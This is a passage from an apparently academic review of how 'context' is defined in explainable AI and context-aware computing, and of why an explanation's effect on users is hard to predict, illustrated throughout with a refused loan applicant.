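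The HIV example gives less support to the stronger claim that designers cannot model context at all. A program could ask for the clinician's estimate first and show the explanation only if that estimate differed from its own. The designer would have set this rule in advance, yet it would respond to a need that changes with every patient. Dourish could answer that the rule works only for the kind of relevance someone has already noticed. If the clinician wanted to use the explanation to teach a student, the program would still hide it whenever the estimates agreed. Both points seem right, which suggests that a model of context can be useful without ever being complete.

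Dourish's reasons for the stronger claim are partly philosophical. He distinguishes positivist theories, which look for descriptions of social life that don't depend on the observer, from phenomenological ones, in which social facts exist only because people recognise and act on them. He considers the two incompatible. Someone who doesn't accept the phenomenological view can agree with all his observations about conversations and still expect a partial model to work.

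The interactional view is also difficult to apply to explanations. According to Dourish, something becomes contextual only when the people involved mutually recognise it. But some factors change how good an explanation is without anyone in the interaction being aware of them. The applicant and the loan officer may not know that the bank has switched to a random forest, but the switch still makes the counterfactual worse advice. Pathologists may follow an AI's suggestions more closely under time pressure without realising it. These factors count as context in the working sense because of their effect, but on Dourish's account they wouldn't count until someone noticed them.

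The two sides are partly describing different things. Dourish asks how people come to a shared understanding of what they are doing, while a designer of explanations usually wants to know what will make the explanation work. Shared understanding is part of what makes an explanation work, particularly when explainer and explainee can talk to each other, but other things matter too.

### What designers made of it

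Dourish offered designers three suggestions, each with an example from his own research, but declined to turn them into step-by-step guidelines.

The first principle is that systems should display their own context. Someone who wants to send a confidential file needs to know whether the connection is secure enough for that purpose. No designer can answer this in advance, so Dourish was working on displays that show the system's current security settings and let the user judge. An explanation that includes its comparison ("compared with the average applicant") would follow the same principle, since the applicant could see that another comparison was possible.

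The second is that users should be able to inspect and change how a system works inside, not just the layout and shortcuts that programs usually let them adjust. The third is that structure should emerge from use. In one kind of software he describes, people arrange documents on a screen like cards on a table, and the system detects the piles and columns they make, so nobody has to define the categories first.

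Chalmers, in *A Historical View of Context*, thought these suggestions were a step in a useful direction but doubted that they avoided the problem. A system can't show every detail of itself all the time, so its designer has to choose what to show and simplify it. The software that detects piles and columns doesn't specify what they are made up of. Users would also have to study the system quite consciously, which fits badly with the ideal of a tool that people use without thinking about it.

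His more general reply is that every computer system stores a limited amount of information in a fixed form. Designers therefore have to reduce and formalise context, and can choose only how. Their choices inevitably influence what users make of a system, but don't determine it. The loan officer and the applicant may negotiate what matters during their call, but somebody else chose the three inputs they have to work with, and nothing they say will add her ten years with another employer to the formula.

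Chalmers also discusses the sociologist Anthony Giddens's criticism that ethnomethodology pays too little attention to absent people and to social structures that outlast any one conversation. He proposes treating the past as part of the present context, including people's memories of similar situations and records of how they have used a tool. For example, if two other banks have refused an applicant without giving reasons, she may hear "your income was the largest factor" as an excuse. Sensors in the room couldn't reveal this, but a record of her earlier applications might.

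The early systems suggest that partial representations of context can be useful. Sorting printers by distance helps even though distance is a tiny part of anyone's situation, and if the order is wrong, the user can pick another printer. An explanation that misjudges what the applicant needs may be harder to correct, because she may not realise that a better one was available. Schilit and colleagues had already warned that automatic changes can confuse people who don't know what the system considers relevant.

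Dourish agreed that context-aware computing deserved its place on the research agenda, but he objected to defining it as a response to features that designers had fixed in advance.

### Is there anything to define?

Seven years before Dourish, the computational linguist Graeme Hirst had gone further, denying in *Context as a Spurious Concept* (1997) that there could be a coherent general theory of context. He was arguing against a proposal by John McCarthy and Saša Buvač to treat contexts as basic, undefined objects in a formal logic, and to use the same logic for many different tasks in AI.

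Hirst compares context to stressors, the things that cause stress. A traffic jam is a stressor for a driver who sees it as a threat, but not for one who welcomes the break. Marriage, a headache or the number 666 can be a stressor for somebody, and ecologists use the same word for what dams do to lakes. Stressors have only their effect in common, so the only way to identify one is to apply it to a possible victim and see what happens. Hirst argues that context is the same, because almost anything can act as context for something.

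His best examples come from language. In 1992, the presidential candidate Ross Perot predicted that a trade agreement would produce a "giant sucking sound" as American jobs left for Mexico. Three years later, in an article on Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, Jesse Jackson applied the phrase to young people being drawn into the prison system. The article hadn't mentioned Perot, but by using his phrase Jackson made him part of the context. A set of contexts fixed in advance could hardly have included this connection.

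Hirst also saw the problem that Dey's definition would face a few years later. If context includes everything that might have been relevant, it includes everything, because someone could always allude to anything, as with Perot's phrase. Limiting context to what people actually use leaves out things they considered and rejected, which also seem to have played a part. Hirst leaned towards a middle position, in which context covers whatever people at least consider using. That works for interpreting a sentence, but for explanations it leaves out influences that nobody considered, as Osmani and van der Meer's definition does.

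To explain why the general idea of context seems so natural even if it is empty, Hirst compares it with absolute motion. People get around well by assuming that objects simply move or stay still, but physicists found that motion only makes sense relative to something else. Hirst thinks that context, similarly, only makes sense relative to a particular effect.

People can have a theory of something they define by its effects. Poisons are defined by what they do, and almost anything is poisonous in a large enough dose, but toxicologists still know a great deal about doses and the organisms that receive them. Hirst likewise accepts that researchers can have theories about the likely stressors of a particular kind of victim, and he sees no problem with formal contexts for limited jobs, such as reconciling databases that make different assumptions about the price of aircraft parts. But he rejects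 a theory that isn't about any particular effect.

This objection doesn't apply to the working sense of context, which is defined by an effect on how good an explanation is. The working sense also avoids the trouble with "can be used to characterise", because researchers can test whether a factor counts as context by varying it, keeping everything else the same and measuring whether the explanation gets better or worse. Mathur and colleagues came close to doing this with urgency, and their results give a reason to count it as context for an older person's satisfaction with a voice assistant's explanations. No comparable result exists for the day of the week, which fits Dey's definition just as easily.

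This definition has two problems. First, it makes it true by definition that context affects explanations, so only claims about particular factors can count as discoveries, such as the claim that urgency changes which source of information people prefer. Second, "how good" is still too general by Hirst's standard, because the same explanation can be good for one purpose and bad for another. If the applicant wants a loan next year, the size of her savings might determine which counterfactual is useful to her, but it makes no difference if she only wants to show that the bank recorded her debt ratio wrongly. Whether her savings are part of the context therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

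## How has explainability research defined context?

Some researchers define context by what the explanation is for. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, use the word for situations in which people seek explanations for different purposes. A loan officer deciding whether to accept a score and a developer looking for a fault in the model are in different contexts, even if both are looking at the same refusal. A doctor and a loan officer can share a context if both want help with a decision. Other researchers define context by the audience, the law or the industry, and their definitions can lead to different advice.

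### Context as the user's objective

Liao and colleagues reason that an explanation fills a gap between what someone understands and what they need to understand to reach their objective. Unlike many earlier frameworks, theirs does not classify people by role. They cite a criticism by Harini Suresh and colleagues that role-based frameworks mix up what people are like with what they want. For example, someone in any role may want to check a model for bias.

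They searched the literature up to December 2020 and built mainly on an earlier study of 16 real AI systems. This gave them six usage contexts:

- model improvement, such as finding and fixing a fault
- capability assessment, or finding out what a new system can and can't do
- decision support, or judging how far to rely on a recommendation
- adapting control, or learning how a system uses one's data in order to adjust it
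- domain learning, or using the model to learn about its subject
- model auditing, such as checking that a system complies with the law

They also collected 12 criteria for a good explanation. Faithfulness, completeness (covering everything the system uses, or applying to many of its decisions) and stability (staying consistent across similar cases) mostly concern the model. Comprehensibility, compactness, actionability, novelty, personalisation and coherence with what the reader already knows depend more on the reader. The other three are interactivity, communicating the AI's uncertainty, and "translucence" (disclosing the explanation's limits). Some of these criteria conflict, since a complete explanation is rarely compact and a novel one may not fit what the reader already believes.

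Liao and colleagues then asked 35 experts in explainable AI to rate the importance of each criterion in each usage context from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications: personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. In a second survey, 32 crowd workers answered the same questions about the investment application after a short training exercise on the criteria. This survey left out model improvement because few crowd workers would have had experience of it.

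The table gives the average ratings for four of the criteria, with the experts' rating first and the crowd workers' second.

| Usage context | Faithfulness | Completeness | Comprehensibility | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement (experts only) | 4.61 | 3.67 | 3.94 | 3.33 |
| Capability assessment | 4.09 / 4.12 | 3.23 / 3.69 | 4.20 / 4.28 | 3.80 / 3.75 |
| Decision support | 4.14 / 4.31 | 3.11 / 3.59 | 3.97 / 4.19 | 4.29 / 3.81 |
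| Adapting control | 4.26 / 4.38 | 3.80 / 3.72 | 3.63 / 3.81 | 4.31 / 3.97 |
| Domain learning | 4.20 / 4.28 | 4.00 / 4.09 | 4.14 / 4.25 | 3.86 / 4.03 |
| Model auditing | 4.54 / 4.78 | 4.37 / 4.19 | 3.49 / 3.72 | 3.89 / 3.97 |

Faithfulness had the highest overall rating in both groups and never fell below 4. The rating for completeness depended much more on the objective. The experts ranked it third of 12 criteria for auditing and last for decision support. One expert explained that completeness matters to someone who needs to understand the whole system, whereas someone using a single prediction needs to know how certain it is. Comprehensibility mattered less for adapting control because, another expert said, the user "has time to stop and think".

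Both groups also gave high ratings to translucence and to communicating uncertainty, which few explanation methods provide. For instance, the bank's attribution of −5 for income comes with no warning that it is only a comparison with the average applicant.

Among the experts, the importance of the criteria varied significantly with the usage context (p = .038) but not with the application. This is weak evidence that the application doesn't matter, because 35 experts spread over five applications is only about seven for each, and the survey could have missed quite large differences. Liao and colleagues also chose all five applications partly because the decisions were high-stakes, so we can't infer from their result whether people want the same qualities in an explanation of a film recommendation as in one of a refused loan.

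The experts and the crowd workers disagreed about some criteria. For adapting control, the experts rated personalisation 2.94, while the crowd workers rated it 4.09. For decision support, the experts valued interactivity more than the crowd workers did. Liao and colleagues suggest that research recommending interactive explanations may have influenced the experts, while users might prefer to get the right explanation without asking for it.

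All these ratings are opinions about imagined tasks, and Liao and colleagues concede that the ratings may not match how people behave. The physicians in Wagner and Schlippe's survey showed this kind of gap between opinion and behavior.

### From ratings to recommendations

Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. A researcher would score an explanation method on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's rating in a given usage context, and add the results.

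An example with only two criteria shows how this could work. Suppose a full table of attributions scores 0.9 out of 1 for completeness and 0.5 for comprehensibility, while a one-sentence counterfactual scores 0.5 and 0.9. Weighted by the experts' ratings for auditing, the table gets 4.37 × 0.9 + 3.49 × 0.5 = 5.68 and the counterfactual gets 5.33. Weighted by their ratings for decision support, the table gets 4.78 and the counterfactual gets 5.13. Changing only the usage context changes which explanation is the better choice.

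Adding scores lets one quality make up for the complete absence of another. For decision support, an entirely false explanation with full marks for comprehensibility and interactivity would get 0 + 3.97 + 4.29 = 8.26. A perfectly faithful one that scored 0.5 for comprehensibility and 0.4 for interactivity would get only 7.84. An easily understood chatbot that invented some missed payments could therefore score higher than the bank's real attributions. Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness would avoid this problem, and would probably be closer to what the participants had in mind when they rated faithfulness so highly.

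### Lists of factors

Most other proposals list several factors and treat the objective as one of them, or leave designers to infer it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) combines technical, legal and economic reasoning. Its main factors are the audience, the operational context, the harm the system could cause, and the law. A designer considers these, looks at the available technical tools, and then chooses how much to explain, taking the costs into account.

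They illustrate the role of the audience with a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can take over. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of how the car made its decisions. Giving the driver that record would be dangerous, and telling the engineer only that the car hadn't recognised the cyclist would be useless. But the driver and the engineer differ in expertise, task and available time, so the example doesn't show which of these matters most.

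Beaudouin and colleagues are unusual in giving costs a central place. They identify seven kinds, and hold that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits to society exceed their costs. One cost is keeping records of decisions. A bank would have to pay for records of every refusal, while much of the benefit would go to applicants who contest a decision or apply again. Those applicants' benefits count under the rule, but a bank doing the calculation alone might leave them out.

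*What are the contextual factors?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), names five factors and suggests which kinds of explanation to prioritise for each. For example, a "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and a "responsibility" explanation tells people whom to contact about it. The ICO based its list of factors on research, particularly with members of the public.

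| Factor | What it covers | Examples of what the ICO suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The sector or setting | Fairness where discrimination is a concern, safety and performance where lives are at risk |
| Impact | Effects on the person and society | Fairness, safety and performance, and consequences where the impact is high |
| Data | What kind of data the model uses, and whether the person can change it | Rationale, plus data and fairness for social data |
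| Urgency | How soon someone must receive or act on the decision | Consequences, and safety and performance |
| Audience | Knowledge and needs of the people receiving the explanation | Rationale for people who know the subject, responsibility for those who don't |

The data factor includes whether people can change the information behind a decision, which also came up in the citizens' juries. They can change their spending after a bank refuses them a loan, for example, but not their genes after a diagnosis. The ICO therefore expects some patients to care more about what the diagnosis means for them and whether it is reliable than about how the system reached it.

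The ICO's advice on urgency is plausible but could be incomplete. The older adults in Mathur and colleagues' study preferred emergency alerts that cited current sensor data, which gives a reason for the alert rather than an assurance that the system is safe. The study doesn't contradict the ICO, though, because participants weren't offered such an assurance.

Another proposal, the SAGE framework (setting, audience, goals and ethics), came from a literature review that started with 13 core papers. It defines context as any information an explanation system needs to meet its audience's goals, usability requirements and ethical expectations. Its developers thought Dey's definition left too much to the designer and treated context as fixed beforehand. They wanted a definition that lets context change as the audience learns more and asks different questions.

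SAGE covers more than the other lists, including some things that are odd to call context. Its setting category includes when and how often people need explanations, but also how incomplete an explanation can be, which is a decision about the explanation itself. Its ethics category includes the carbon footprint of producing explanations. A bank may have good reasons to choose a method that uses less electricity, but that choice doesn't affect whether an applicant understands why the bank refused her. SAGE's developers left testing it in a real workplace to later research.

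VXAI, a 2025 framework for evaluating explanations, uses "contextuality" more narrowly, for a technical property of evaluation metrics rather than the situation of the person who receives an explanation.

### What the proposals include

The four proposals overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. The table compares them using Langer and colleagues' four elements.

| Proposal | Stakeholder | Task | System | Environment |
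|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaudouin and colleagues | Yes, as audience | Partly, through the operational context | Partly, through the harm it could cause | Yes, as law and operational context |
| ICO | Yes, as audience | Not a separate factor | Partly, through its data | Yes, as domain, impact and urgency |
| SAGE | Yes, as audience | Yes, as goals | Not a separate factor | Yes, as setting |
| Liao and colleagues | No, though they accept that it matters | Yes, as the objective | No | No |

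None of them makes the type of model a contextual factor. Beaudouin and colleagues consider the technology in a later step, when choosing an explanation method. But Günther and colleagues showed that the model also affects what people can safely do with an explanation, so it matters for more than the choice of method. If a bank replaced its formula with a random forest and used the same data, its entries under the ICO's five factors would stay the same.

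The four elements aren't a neutral standard either. Langer and colleagues include no separate element for costs or ethics. A proposal can cover all four elements and still give poor advice. Liao and colleagues' proposal covers only one, but it gives the most detailed advice about which qualities matter.

### Two recommendations for the same applicant

The ICO's factors and Liao and colleagues' usage contexts would lead the bank to explain its refusal differently. For the ICO, lending is a domain where there are established standards for giving reasons and where discrimination is a concern. The refusal has a significant impact on the applicant, the data describe her finances and employment, the decision isn't especially urgent, and she is a member of the public. The bank should probably give its reasons in plain language, as lenders normally do. It should also tell her where it got her figures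 and what it has done to prevent bias.

Liao and colleagues would first need to know what she wants. If she wants to get the loan next time, the closest usage context is adapting control, although it fits imperfectly because she can change her finances but not the system. For this context, the experts gave their four highest ratings to communicating uncertainty, interactivity, translucence and faithfulness. These ratings suggest a counterfactual that states its conditions and lets her ask further questions. The bank could tell her that a debt ratio of 15% will be enough as long as her income doesn't fall. If she asked what would happen if she waited, it could add that a ratio of 20% would be enough after another year in her job, and 25% after two. But none of the 12 criteria specifically requires information about bias.

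Suppose she decides to contest the refusal instead. The ICO's five factors stay the same, so the bank would have no reason to change its explanation. For Liao and colleagues, her context has changed, but their list leaves out contesting a decision because they focused on more immediate uses. The closest match is auditing, for which the experts rated completeness much higher and actionability lower.

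Liao and colleagues' definition, in turn, omits the user's knowledge, which the ICO would take into account. For an applicant with statistical training, the ICO might suggest adding details of the system's performance. Liao and colleagues' definition places her in the same usage context as any other applicant who wants the loan, though they acknowledge that users' characteristics may also change which criteria matter.

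A bank that sends thousands of letters rarely knows what each applicant wants, so it may have to guess from the kind of information the ICO lists. If it can ask them, Liao and colleagues' approach makes better use of the answers. The bank could combine the two by sending a letter based on the ICO's factors and then asking whether the applicant wants to get the loan next time or contest the decision.

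### A situation and what people make of it

People can also interpret the same circumstances differently and so need different explanations. Suppose two applicants have identical figures and receive identical refusals on the same day. One applicant's previous bank reconsidered decisions whenever customers asked, so she treats the refusal as the start of a negotiation and looks for something to dispute. The other takes it as final and starts planning for next year.

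Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026), in *Social explainable AI*, distinguish a situation from a context. The situation is the set of circumstances in which an explanation takes place, and the context is an interpretation of that situation, which people construct step by step. In the same book, *Models of the situation, the explanandum, and the interaction partner* (Buhl, Vollmer and colleagues, 2026) discusses how an explaining system could model the situation, the thing to be explained and the person it is talking to. One tool it discusses is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network of linked items.

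This view resembles Dourish's, since people produce the context as they interact. But it also includes facts that nobody has noticed, such as an unannounced change of model, which Dourish's account had trouble including. These facts are part of the situation even though they aren't part of anyone's interpretation of it. The working sense of context covers both the situation and people's interpretations of it.

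One could argue that the two applicants were in different situations, because they had different experiences with banks. If the bank had recorded those experiences, it might have predicted how each would read the letter. So the distinction depends partly on how much of a person's history counts as part of the situation. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a bank will never record everything that affects how applicants read its letters, and it can learn more by talking to them.

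What is relevant may also change during the conversation. "Context is dynamic," Vollmer says in Paderborn University's *Looking at explanations of AI in context*, giving a person's linguistic background as an example of something that may matter at first. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Explanation as a social practice* (2020), that a successful explanation has to take account of how the explainee's understanding progresses as well as where it starts. For example, an applicant who doesn't know what a debt ratio is needs a definition first, but repeating it once she has it would get in the way.

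These ideas have a precedent in research on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. In the 1990s, Patrick Brézillon, who later helped compare about 150 definitions of context, argued that a system and its user should build explanations together. He described context as what constrains a step in solving a problem without being an explicit part of it. Some of what people know is irrelevant to the current step, while other knowledge is relevant but stays in the background until they need part of it and organise that part for use. For example, the bank's rule that only the current job counts stays in the background until an applicant asks about an earlier employer.

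### Is the explainee part of the context?

The ICO, SAGE and Beaudouin and colleagues all include the audience in the context, but others separate the two. *Does tone matter* (2026), a study of route recommendations for public transport, distinguishes "situational context" from differences between users and between domains. In urgent situations, the 150 participants in its online experiment liked humorous and empathetic tones less than neutral or authoritative ones.

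*Sensible AI* (2022) reverses the lists' approach by treating a person's social and organisational context as one of that person's properties, along with their experience of AI and their attitude towards it. *Uncommon ground* makes it hard to separate the person from the context in another way. It argues that people who use household robots and generally trust them will probably ask for an explanation when the robot does something unexpected. The need for an explanation then comes from a mismatch between the person's expectations and the robot's behaviour, rather than from either one alone.

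Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano (2025), in *A BFO-based ontological analysis of entities in Social XAI*, try to formally define the explainer, the explainee, the context and other entities separately, using a general system for classifying what exists. Formal definitions would help researchers notice when they are using the same word differently, but wouldn't be enough to determine which use is best for designing explanations.

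Part of this disagreement is only about words. A researcher who compares novices with experts learns the same thing whether or not she calls expertise "context". The definition matters more in reviews of the evidence. A reviewer of "contextual effects" who counted differences between people would include Chen and colleagues' comparison of tutors with other participants, while one who counted only differences between situations would leave it out. The two reviewers could reach different conclusions about how much context matters even if they agreed about every experiment.

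Even within a broad definition of context, keeping the explainee distinct is also useful in practice, because a designer can then ask whether an explanation that suits a particular person still suits her when she is in a hurry.

### Can the factors be separated?

Listing the factors makes them look independent, as if a designer could consider the audience, then the urgency, and add up the results. The ICO calls domain "perhaps the most crucial" factor, but tells organisations to consider impact case by case and in combination with everything else. This is sensible, though the guidance has no rule for the hardest part, which is deciding what to do when factors conflict. In an urgent decision about an expert, for example, the urgency favours reassurance and the expertise favours a detailed rationale.

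The factors in SAGE overlap by definition. Its setting includes whatever affects comprehension, which depends partly on what the audience already knows. Replacing a novice with an expert would therefore change both the audience and the setting, much as changing the explainee changed both A and C in the definitions that use a letter for context.

Liao and colleagues' surveys provide a small test of separability. Experts and crowd workers differed in their overall priorities (p = .002), but there was no sign that this difference depended on the usage context (p = .529). If this held more generally, a designer could adjust for the person and for the objective separately. The result is weak evidence for separability, however, because detecting such a dependence usually takes a much larger sample than detecting an overall difference, and the surveys had only 67 participants. The crowd workers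 also considered only investment, while the experts were spread over five applications.

The experiments on voice assistants and on tone suggest the opposite. Mathur and colleagues found interactions with both urgency and the assistant's manner. *Does tone matter* reports that some tones are more sensitive to the situation than others, so a designer can't apply one ranking of tones everywhere.

### Can a list be complete?

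Most people who compile these lists don't claim they are complete. Beaudouin and colleagues introduce their four factors with "such as", and the ICO calls its five "key". Liao and colleagues say their lists of contexts and criteria are necessarily incomplete but comprehensive enough for their purposes. SAGE's developers doubted that anyone could categorise every question an explanation might answer.

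Researchers don't even agree on what kind of thing to list. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) organises the design of explanations around who needs one, what they need explained and how to deliver it. In March 2025, Cimiano circulated a call for conference papers that still included the question of what a useful classification of explanation contexts would look like. Rohlfing and colleagues offer a framework for contextual factors but also describe context as unfolding in the interaction. The two views are compatible if the framework is a starting point that can be corrected during the interaction.

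A designer who used Liao and colleagues' six contexts as a checklist could easily overlook people who want to contest a decision, and such cases aren't rare. What a list omits may depend on how researchers compile it. Liao and colleagues drew mainly on a study of existing AI systems, and a person refused a loan usually isn't a user of the bank's system. The ICO asked members of the public and included whether people can change the data about them, which matters a great deal to someone refused a loan.

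## Why is it hard to predict how context will change an explanation's effect?

Even a complete list of contextual factors would not let a designer predict whether a particular explanation will help a loan applicant. The designer would also need to know how much each factor matters and whether its effect depends on the others. Larger experiments could supply some of this knowledge. The rest is harder to get, however large the experiments, because people change as they use explanations and are often wrong about which ones help them.

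### More situations than anyone can test

Even a fairly short list of five stakeholder groups, six tasks, four kinds of system and five environments produces 5 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 600 situations. Testing four types of explanation in each would take 2,400 experimental conditions and, with 50 participants per condition, 120,000 people. For comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues had data from 451 experiments in October 2026, and those covered people working with generative AI in general, with or without explanations. Even if each experiment had studied a different one of the 600 situations, about a quarter of them would still be untested.

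Fifty people per condition isn't many, either. If each person makes one decision and about 70% get it right, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Most experiments reduce this margin by having each person make many decisions.

If the effects of the factors simply added up, a researcher could describe the effect of one type of explanation with 17 numbers instead of 600. One number would give the effect in a baseline situation, and the other 16 would give the change for each alternative stakeholder group (4), task (5), system (3) and environment (4). She could estimate all 17 from a small fraction of the 600 situations and predict the rest by addition.

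Interaction effects remove some or all of that shortcut, depending on how complicated they are. If the factors interact only in pairs, so that urgency changes the effect of expertise but no third factor alters that change, she needs another 95 numbers, or 112 in total. If any combination can differ from what the pairs predict, she needs all 600 again.

Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. Suppose an experiment compares experts with novices, and half of each group is in a hurry. The estimate of how much hurry changes the gap between them will be twice as uncertain as the estimate of the gap itself. Measuring an interaction as large as the gap with the same relative precision therefore takes four times as many people, and measuring an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

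Researchers have studied some situations more than others. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI systems. It groups the studies by Liao and colleagues' six usage contexts, with some studies in more than one group.

| Usage context | Healthcare studies (of 82) |
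|---|---|
| Decision support | 50 |
| Capability assessment | 24 |
| Domain learning | 9 |
| Model improvement | 3 |
| Model auditing | 1 |
| Adapting control | 0 |

The zero may partly reflect the review's rules, which left out systems that recommend food or general changes in behaviour to healthy people. But the studies were narrow in other ways too. Participants included people with medical training in 75 of them, and only three looked at how people who had experienced a health condition responded to explanations. Only four explicitly compared different explanation methods. Case difficulty was the only feature of the situation that any of them measured, so they provide no evidence about time pressure. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

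A hospital can therefore find some evidence on how explanations affect doctors' diagnoses, but almost none on how to explain a decision to a patient or an auditor.

Pooling existing experiments doesn't solve the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the variation between their results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. They found several characteristics associated with how much people benefited from AI. For example, crowd workers benefited less than other participants. But crowd workers may also do different tasks, with different systems and for lower stakes. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so they can't tell which ones matter when several occur together. They treat these results as ideas for new experiments.

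### What matters may become clear only during use

Dourish argued that people settle what is relevant as they act, which would make some of the 600 situations impossible to specify beforehand. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reports some evidence for a moderate version of this. In research by co-author Lamia Alam, people used a simulated AI system for medical diagnosis. Explanations affected their trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. An average over the whole session would hide most of this effect.

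Mueller and colleagues think it may be difficult for an algorithm to predict when an explanation will be timely and relevant. Changes of diagnosis should be easy enough to detect. Errors are harder to detect, since a system that could reliably identify its own errors could usually avoid them.

An explanation's effect depends partly on the person who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. They spent much less time on the suggestion and explanation when the AI agreed with their first choice. Whether a person reads an explanation carefully may therefore depend on an opinion she hasn't yet formed when the designer writes the explanation. People also use explanations for purposes nobody planned. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which users of interpretability tools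 typically did not use them as the designers had intended, so testing the intended use would not have predicted the actual use well.

We can still make some useful predictions, such as that people read explanations more carefully when they disagree with the AI. A bank might learn from its records that loan officers study about one explanation in ten, and plan for that without knowing which ones they will study.

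### Explanations change the people who use them

Experiments usually measure people's first encounter with an explanation, whereas a loan officer may see thousands of explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis to find out how much the participants could have learned. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed during the study.

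The effect of explanations seemed to depend heavily on whether people also got feedback. Berger and colleagues compared people working with an AI system to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they had both, it did about 0.3 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range included no difference. Without explanations, feedback didn't seem to matter. This may be part of why the 2024 analysis found no average effect of explanations, since 148 of its 172 results with explanations came from conditions without feedback.

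The evidence is still limited because none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other characteristics one at a time and the direction of the results stayed the same, but they don't claim to have shown a causal effect.

If they are right, an experiment without feedback would underestimate how much explanations help in a job with good feedback. In lending, feedback is slow and incomplete. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid. An explanation that helps people in a laboratory, where they see the right answer after every decision, might not help her.

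Even the order in which people see explanations could matter. In an exploratory analysis of their visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that students who began with a language model's explanations were right 43.1% of the time early in the task, compared with 20.0% for those who began with another kind. The explanations may have caused this gap, or it may be due to chance, because the groups were small. But if the first explanations people see have a lasting effect, the same explanation could have different effects on two people who differ only in which explanations they saw earlier.

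The people affected by decisions adapt too. Martens and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can reveal a bank's threshold, for example by stating the income that would have been enough. Suppose the applicant learns that a debt ratio of 15% would get her the loan, and she borrows from her brother to pay off her bank debts. Her recorded ratio falls to 15% and her score rises to 45, so the bank approves her, although she owes as much as before. If many applicants did this, the debt ratio would predict repayment less accurately. The bank would have to change the formula, and its old explanations would no longer be correct.

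### People misjudge what helps them

Researchers could save a lot of time if they could ask people which explanations work. Some recent experiments tested this approach with "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. For example, a bank might write, "We refused your application because of the outcome of our assessment."

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared placebic explanations with actionable ones, which tell people something they can use in the task. People with actionable explanations improved the most between practice and test, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent helping them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found that actionable explanations improved performance. It concludes that a similar study with only a user survey might have found placebic explanations as good as actionable ones, and neither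 better than no explanation.

Individual preferences don't seem to be a much better guide. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people used explanations in words, maps of important features, and decision trees. Most preferred words, and on average people did better with words than with the feature maps. But those who preferred the feature maps did not do best with them. Thirty people is a small sample for comparing subgroups, so this result is only a reason to check preferences against performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which people's ratings of how explainable a system was correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

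Designers misjudge explanations as well. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) define a "pitfall" as a harmful effect of an explanation that nobody intended or foresaw, such as unwarranted trust in the system. They contrast pitfalls with "dark patterns", designs that deliberately trick people, though someone who discovers a pitfall can use it on purpose.

One example is an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another used ordinary language without reasons, and the third only displayed numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was. Participants weren't told what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to.

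People with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with a background associated numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to use them later, even though they couldn't make sense of them at the time. Those without one couldn't understand the numbers either, and took this as a sign that the AI was intelligent. The researchers had expected neither reaction. Ehsan and Riedl conclude that we "do not yet know enough to predict when, how, and why" an explanation will cause such harm.

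This result shows why it is hard to predict an explanation's effect from the user's expertise. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, but to different extents and for different reasons, so the same remedy might not work for both. A label such as "estimated value of turning left" could make the numbers less mysterious to a beginner but confirm an expert's belief that they were useful.

### When the experiment isn't the job

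The obvious way around these obstacles is to test an explanation in the setting where people will use it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, called this "application-grounded" evaluation, in which real people do real tasks, and distinguished it from studies in which real people do simplified tasks and from tests that involve no people. Application-grounded evaluation is expensive, so most researchers have used substitutes, such as having crowd workers predict house prices.

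*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, shows how much can depend on the details. They repeated a 2021 experiment on fraud detection at an online retailer. Both experiments used real transactions, the retailer's own random forest and the same three professional fraud analysts, so the original was far more realistic than most. The original found that explanations made the analysts more accurate.

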